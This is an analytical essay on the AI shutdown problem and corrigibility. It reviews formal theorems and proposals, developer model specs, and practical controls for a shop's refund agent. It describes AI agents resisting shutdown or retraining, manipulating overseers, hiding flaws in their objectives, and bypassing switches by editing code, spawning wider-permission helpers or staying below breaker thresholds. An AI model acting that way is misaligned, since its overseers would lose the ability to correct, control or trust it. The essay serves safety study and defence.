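Thornley (2024) proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* that suggest useful agents will often try to influence their shutdown button. The first theorem is that an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent people from pressing the button, and one that prefers to shut down will try to make them press it. This theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent does not object to manipulating the button as such.

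The second theorem suggests that most useful agents will have a preference between stopping early and continuing. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, and can rank every outcome consistently, it can be neutral about at most 6 of these pairs. In each of the others, at least 30, it prefers one run to the other.

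The third theorem is about patience. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A more patient agent would give up more, and much of an agent's usefulness depends on its patience.

In all three theorems, pressing the button ends the agent's run. The first theorem would probably extend to partial shutdowns, because its argument depends only on a preference between two outcomes, and an agent can prefer having a refund tool to not having one. The incentive to prevent a partial shutdown would be weaker. If losing the tool lowers the agent's utility by 40 and full shutdown lowers it by 100, removing a 50% chance of losing the tool raises its expected utility by 20, while removing a 50% chance of full shutdown raises it by 50. But after a partial shutdown, the agent is still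 running and can try to get the tool back.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a long run with 50 paperclips to an equally long run with 10, but have no preference between any long run and any short one. It would therefore not give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown, even if its goals were bad. Thornley and colleagues found that a method for training such preferences worked well in simple agents.

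This proposal fits full shutdown much better than partial shutdown. Removing the refund tool doesn't shorten the run. If an agent could pay 50 refunds in 100 steps with the tool and none without it, it would be comparing two runs of the same length, and the proposal allows it to prefer the one with the tool. The same goes for retraining an agent and then letting it continue. Thornley explicitly sets aside whether the agent accepts modification. The proposal might cover rolling back to an earlier model, if replacing the current version counts as the end of its run.

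In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that results like these establish a serious danger. A dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running may stop when someone asks it to, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thornley replies that nobody can yet confirm that training has made an agent's respect for such requests general or strong enough.

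Thorstad also argues that indifference to the length of a run hurts an agent's performance. In a simple game where playing longer earns more coins, an indifferent agent will still choose the short game about half the time. In the shop, such an agent might not renew an expiring login, even though customers were waiting.

### Obedience and ranked objectives

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines control as a property of the agent and its overseer together. The agent must always shut down on request. It must also ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, so the agent can't hide reasons to stop. And it must be cautious, meaning that stopping it does no harm on average. Without caution, the refund agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for instance by keeping the shop's only record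 of late orders. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three requirements doesn't leave the human worse off on average.

They consider only a single instruction to shut down or not, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction. A partly disabled agent could still resist. Their definition also permits some manipulation about matters other than shutdown, provided the agent does enough good to make up for it. An agent could therefore satisfy the definition while misleading staff about whether to turn off refunds. However, the model can represent a command that takes effect without a decision by the agent, such as revoking a key.

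*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a variable with two values, on and off.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the single goal with five ranked objectives. The agent should wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid closing off future options, and do its task, in that order. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for violating any of the other four. Nayebi, the paper's author, proves that in a one-step version of the off-switch game, this agent meets four of the five conditions for corrigibility. The fifth, about helpers, doesn't arise in that game.

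The human in Nayebi's model can answer a proposal only with "on" or "off", and "off" is permanent. A manager who wanted to refuse one refund would have to shut the agent down for good. The agent also waits for approval before every action, and the shop's staff couldn't keep up with the requests.

Modification is even harder to handle. Nayebi's agent loses utility if it changes its own objectives or gets a human to change them, a penalty meant to discourage tampering. The agent compares the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so blocking a retraining that staff had already planned should also lower its utility. But if it noticed a flaw in its own objectives, it would have a reason not to report it, since the report might lead someone to fix the flaw. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to help with such corrections.

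Nayebi extends the proof to longer tasks and to agents that create helpers, but the extension applies only to extremely impatient agents. Let γ be the value of a reward one step away as a share of its value now. The proof requires a safety margin greater than 8γ ÷ (1 − γ) times the fourth objective's weight. The margin is also smaller than that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. For an agent that has learned its objectives imperfectly, the proof's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra step, so it soon guarantees nothing. Nayebi presents the work as a guide for further research, not as a finished solution for today's language models.

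### What developers ask of their models

Leading developers' published expectations cover more kinds of correction than most of these formal models do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them not to undermine their legitimate overseers' ability to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. For now, Anthropic gives this priority over Claude's wider ethical judgement because training may have given the model bad values without anyone noticing.

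The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to adopt goals of their own such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, or accumulating credentials and computing power.

A refund agent that followed Anthropic's document could decline to write a misleading letter to a customer, but it couldn't restore its own payment key, even if it was sure the shop had made a mistake. The word "adjust" presumably covers removing a tool, though neither company's document discusses partial shutdown in detail.

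These documents describe the behavior the companies are trying to train, but training doesn't always succeed. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, and some deployed agents have weakened their own monitoring. Thorstad considers the tests poor evidence of catastrophic risk because they involved no serious harm, and because clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in a follow-up with three leading models. The deployed cases are harder to dismiss because they weren't staged.

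### External control or a willing agent?

One position is that operators don't need the agent's cooperation if they control enough of what surrounds it. Perez notes, for example, that Hugging Face's own defences stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

External controls are also easier to test than dispositions. The shop can revoke a key and then attempt a refund to check that it fails. Thornley points out that if developers train an agent not to block its shutdown button in several particular ways, they can't yet tell whether it has learned to leave the button alone or only to avoid those methods. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has altered it, though it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

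The opposing position is that corrigibility is a disposition, and that switches stop working once an agent can affect them. Soares and colleagues compare external restraints to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. An agent disposed to resist will keep looking for a way to do so, and a sufficiently capable one may find a way its designers never considered, possibly through a person like the one holding Armstrong's detonator.

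An agent may also accept a pause yet resist being changed. Suppose it wants to pay as many refunds as possible over the next year. A week's pause would prevent about 2% of those refunds. Retraining that removes the goal would prevent nearly all of them, so the agent has about fifty times as much to lose. It might accept every pause, partly to avoid seeming to need retraining. A long record of accepted partial shutdowns is therefore weak evidence that an agent would accept a change to its goals.

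Supporters of external control can reply that nobody yet knows how to produce or verify the right disposition, so operators who waited for it would have no protection in the meantime. Operators can also narrow the agent's access until there is little left to exploit. An agent disposed to pay refunds can't pay any if it has no way to move money, however long it searches.

The best reply is that agents need access to be useful. The shop's agent needs to email people, read documents and start helpers, and each of these could give it a way around a switch. Operators can close only the routes they know about, and they will be tempted to open more as they give the agent more work.

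The case for external control is stronger for an agent with a few tools, whose operators can list everything it can reach, and much weaker for an agent that writes the software its operators use to control it. In either case, being able to switch off part of a system doesn't make the system corrigible. Partial shutdown lets people correct the system as long as it can't reach the controls, but a corrigible system wouldn't interfere with them even if it could.

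### Keeping the agent away from its switches

Whichever position is right, the agent must have no write access to its switches or their logs. The switches include everything that determines whether a control works: feature flags, keys, spending limits, the circuit breaker's thresholds, the safety classifier's settings, and the backups needed for a rollback.

An agent may also be able to bypass a shutdown switch indirectly. If it can't change the refund flag but can edit the shop's code, it could remove the line that checks the flag. It could also start a helper with wider permissions, or change the installation tool so that the next release restores its access. Agents that maintain software need particular care. Chandratre and Datar's system for DoorDash, for example, uses language models to clean up old feature flags. A system like that shouldn't be able to delete an emergency switch just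 because nobody has used it for a year.

The program that carries out tool calls should write the log, because an agent that reports its own actions can leave some out. The agent can still read a notice that refunds are off, because it needs to tell customers. It probably shouldn't be able to read the exact thresholds that trigger a circuit breaker, since it could then stay just below them.

The shop can test most of this directly. Staff would log in with the agent's credentials, then with each helper's, and try to turn refunds back on, raise the spending limit and delete a log entry. Every attempt should fail and appear in the log. Staff should repeat the test whenever they give the agent a new tool.

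The agent can still ask a manager to turn refunds back on, and its argument may be persuasive. Checking that the manager's command is genuine won't help if the agent has misled the manager. She should therefore base her decision on the log and new test refunds, and treat the agent's explanation as a claim to check.
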